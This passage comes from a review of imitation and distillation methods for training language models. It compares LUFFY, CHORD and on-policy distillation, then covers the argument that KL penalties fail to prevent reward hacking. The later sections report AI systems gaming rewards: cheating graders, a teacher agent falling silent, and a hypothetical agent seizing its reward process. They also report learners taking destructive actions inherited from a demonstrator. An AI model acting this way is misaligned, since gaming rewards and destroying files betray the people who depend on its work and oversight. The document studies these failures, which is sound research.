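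The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of a demonstrated token, treating φ as a constant and before multiplying by the advantage or μ.

| Learner's probability | Plain imitation loss | Importance ratio only | LUFFY | CHORD with token weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
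| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

LUFFY gives a token with probability 0.01 about eight times as much weight as CHORD does. This helps if the token is part of a useful idea and hurts if it is a quirk of R1's style. The weight depends only on the token's probability, so it is the same in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model for the mathematics and general reasoning (MMLU-Pro) tests and a smaller one for the tool use tests. For the third row, they cloned R1 until the clone's test score peaked.

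| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 | 76.1 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, decaying μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, token weight | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

The token-weighted version beat reinforcement learning alone on every test, but it beat cloning followed by reinforcement learning by only about a point on each AIME exam. With a fixed μ and no token weight, the learner could do worse than with reinforcement learning alone, and a μ as low as 0.02 brought no significant gain. A constant imitation weight also held the learner back in kickstarting and other earlier methods.

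With the decaying μ, the learner learned R1's verbosity as well as its skill. Its mathematics answers averaged 6,081 tokens, close to R1's 6,132, while those from the version with the token weight averaged 2,444. Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker demonstrator whose style was closer to the learner's. Both versions of CHORD still outperformed the alternatives, and the methods that relied most on imitation could gain more from the weaker demonstrator than from R1.

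### Software errors in the comparisons

Limozin, Durech and colleagues reported in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026) that many of these comparisons had used badly trained clones. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, made the optimiser use only the first part of each batch. A smaller bug in another package gave the wrong weight to solutions of different lengths. The bugs affected the clones in LUFFY's comparison but not LUFFY itself, which ran on different software.

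With the bugs fixed, cloning alone averaged 52.2 on the six mathematics tests, and cloning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0. LUFFY's published score was 50.1, and Limozin and colleagues got 46.3 in a single rerun. Cloning followed by just 50 steps of reinforcement learning still averaged 55.6 and used about 45 per cent less compute than LUFFY.

The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7, LUFFY 14.4, and the best of five mixed methods 21.5. A learner that rarely solves a problem gains little from reinforcement learning, so it makes sense to start with cloning and add reward once it can solve some.

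Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD, but listed it among methods whose comparisons may need checking. They also point out that mixing in demonstrations might still help a learner already trained with proper cloning. Their results cover two models, trained only on mathematics. But for now, LUFFY's advantage over cloning followed by reinforcement learning seems to come from the bugs.

### On-policy distillation

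LUFFY and CHORD copy finished solutions, so distribution shift is a problem once the learner writes something R1 would not have written. *On-policy distillation* avoids this. The learner writes the text, and the demonstrator gives its own probability for each token the learner chose. The advantage of token t is

A_t = log(π_D(y_t|s_t) / π(y_t|s_t))

where y_t is the token and s_t is the text before it. If the learner gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the demonstrator gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.1. If the demonstrator gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.3. Averaged over the learner's choices, this is the reverse KL with its sign changed, so training on it pulls the learner towards the demonstrator. As in DAgger and kickstarting, the advice covers the states that the learner actually reaches. It also applies to every token, while a checked answer gives one number for the whole text.

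Developers now use the method to combine several specialists. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the developers of that model first cloned a general model, then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. Finally, the general model answered questions from all these areas while the specialist for each area scored its tokens. The full advantage was

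log(π_D / π) + α · A_reward

where A_reward comes from checking the answer. Dividing by α gives reinforcement learning with an imitation weight of 1/α.

| Test | Before distillation | Best demonstrator | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
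| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Across the 12 tests in the developers' table, the learner beat its best demonstrator on eight and did worse on four. One of the four was creative writing, where the best demonstrator was the learner's own earlier version, so distillation made the learner worse. The table has no safety test, although one of the specialists was trained for safety.

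Other developers have adopted the approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes it as the main technique for merging that model's specialists, each with its own weight. The model has more than ten specialists, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and *Motif 3* (2026) seven. Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 send each question to the specialist for its subject, whereas methods for control tasks have to work out which demonstrator to follow.

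Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 also leave out the task reward at this stage, so imitation is the whole loss. Only what a specialist learned from its own rewards can correct its mistakes.

The gains may not require on-policy scoring. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned copying of the specialists' text works just as well, and that merging the specialists' weights recovers most of the benefit. The match between learner and demonstrator also matters. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how much their most likely next tokens overlap, and treats low overlap as a sign that the learner will have difficulty using the demonstrator's advice.

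### When the demonstrator's scores mislead

Even when a demonstrator accurately shows what it would do next, copying it can make a weaker learner perform worse. Suppose a solution can continue with a shortcut or a slow method. The demonstrator chooses the shortcut 80 per cent of the time, and the learner chooses each half the time. But the learner finishes the shortcut correctly only 20 per cent of the time and the slow method 60 per cent. If the learner copies the demonstrator's choices, its success rate falls from 40 to 28 per cent. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that, in general, a small step towards the demonstrator lowers the learner's expected reward whenever the demonstrator tends to favour tokens from which the learner does worse.

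Whole solutions can get misleading scores as well. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) reports that, throughout training, a substantial share of solutions had scores that conflicted with whether their answers were correct. A wrong solution can score well if it resembles the demonstrator's usual writing, and a right one can score badly if it doesn't. The paper proposes discarding these solutions, which requires answers that a program can check.

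In one setting in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the demonstrator gave higher scores to overlong and repetitive text, and training collapsed as the learner produced more of it. Excluding such text from training reversed the collapse, and starting from a cleaner learner avoided it. The learner earned high scores without writing good answers, which is an example of *reward hacking*, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Here the reward was the imitation signal itself.

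### The argument against relying on a KL penalty

Researchers have long hoped that imitation would prevent reward hacking. Developers often train a language model on human text, then train it further with reinforcement learning and a reverse-KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The reasoning is that if people would never do something terrible, a model that stays close to an imitation of people won't either.

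Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this does not follow. Their argument has four premises:

1. The reward is only a rough measure of what the designers want, so policies that earn nearly the maximum are likely to be bad. A capable agent might, for example, take control of the process that sets its reward.
2. The penalty keeps the agent close to an imitator of people, not to the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to things those people would never do, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
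3. An imitator that prefers simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.
4. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward can be simple to describe, for instance "do whatever gets the most reward".

The second premise matters because a small KL from the person to the imitator and a small KL from the agent to the imitator do not guarantee a small KL from the agent to the person. Suppose a person never takes some action, while the imitator and the agent both give it a probability of 1 per cent. The KL from the person to the imitator is 0.01 and the KL from the agent to the imitator is 0, but the KL from the agent to the person is infinite.

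Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue reward. The data can't rule out this second explanation, because the event has never happened. If describing the event and the switch takes 30 extra bits, the imitator gives these explanations at least a 2⁻³⁰ share of its belief, about one in a billion. An agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward after the event at a total KL of at most 30 bits, or about 21 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), however long it goes on to act.

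More data on human behaviour hardly helps the imitator. It affects the bound only by making the simplest event still to come harder to describe, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. The bound also does not depend on how decent the people were. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the KL-penalised optimum given earlier as the result of updating a prior belief on the reward. The imitator's small errors are part of that prior, and a large enough reward can amplify them.

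### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and an agent trained by PPO learned to choose the teacher's words. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation instead of a penalty.

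With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for more replies. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent.

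A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in this way in even one of 22,000 real conversations. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often. A low KL per token therefore gives little assurance when the text is long.

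The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show while using little of the budget. It does not test the fourth premise, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward, and nothing dangerous happened. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure and that the ideal imitator is unrealistic. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists within the budget. Training might not find that policy, and a much tighter budget would exclude it, along with many useful improvements.

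Their own solution is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns it. If three explanations put an action at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator assigns it 0, so an agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator never takes that action. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help before acting, much like Plaut and colleagues' learner. With high probability, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as close to the person. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator at a practical scale.

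### Measurements of reward hacking

No published reply seems to address the theorem directly, but later experiments have tested KL penalties in practice. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a learner trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the learner did better without the penalty. So the penalty can help when the reward is flawed, but improving the reward may work better.

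It can also fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes, citing earlier work. Suppose the imitator gives a worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10 million. Raising that frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10,000 to the average reward but less than 0.01 nats to the KL divergence from the imitator.

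The most direct measurement is in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), where a small model trained on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, it cheated in 49.8 per cent of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, since its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar result outside language models. Even when the reference policy was known to be safe, often no single λ both stopped the hacking and allowed the best legitimate performance.

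These studies show less reward hacking, but their penalties kept the learner near its own starting point or a safe reference policy, not near a stronger model teaching it the task. LUFFY and CHORD don't use such a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some other recent training methods omit it too. Yan and colleagues say that checking answers by rule largely avoids reward hacking, but their main results don't measure it.

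*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) tracked hacking during training. A second network learned to tell the learner's text from the demonstrator's, and the learner earned reward when this network misclassified its text as the demonstrator's. The learner began writing excessively long answers after about 300 steps when the second network was fixed, but showed no sign of hacking over thousands of steps when the two trained together. Both setups used imitation, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation reduces the hacking of a task reward.

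### What learners pick up from a harmful demonstrator

Copying can also introduce cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models were trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. This was enough to greatly increase cheating in some models during later reinforcement learning.

Removing the visible bad examples from a demonstrator's records may not stop learners from picking up its bad behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), learners copied cleaned-up records from a demonstrator that habitually took destructive actions. Even when they were free to investigate before acting, they chose destructive actions 21.7 percentage points more often than the original model, compared with less than 2 points for learners trained on control data. *Imprinting* (2026) found that learners became more or less willing to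 accept harm in line with their demonstrator's attitude, including with on-policy distillation.

Both studies measured learners only after training. No study seems to have counted harmful acts while a language model was learning from a stronger one, or shown that the imitation loss made them rarer. On-policy distillation has the same timing problem as other imitation losses. If a learner writes a command that deletes files and the computer runs it at once, the demonstrator's low score comes too late to save them. Developers can limit the damage by running such learners in isolated environments, but the imitation loss doesn't provide that protection.
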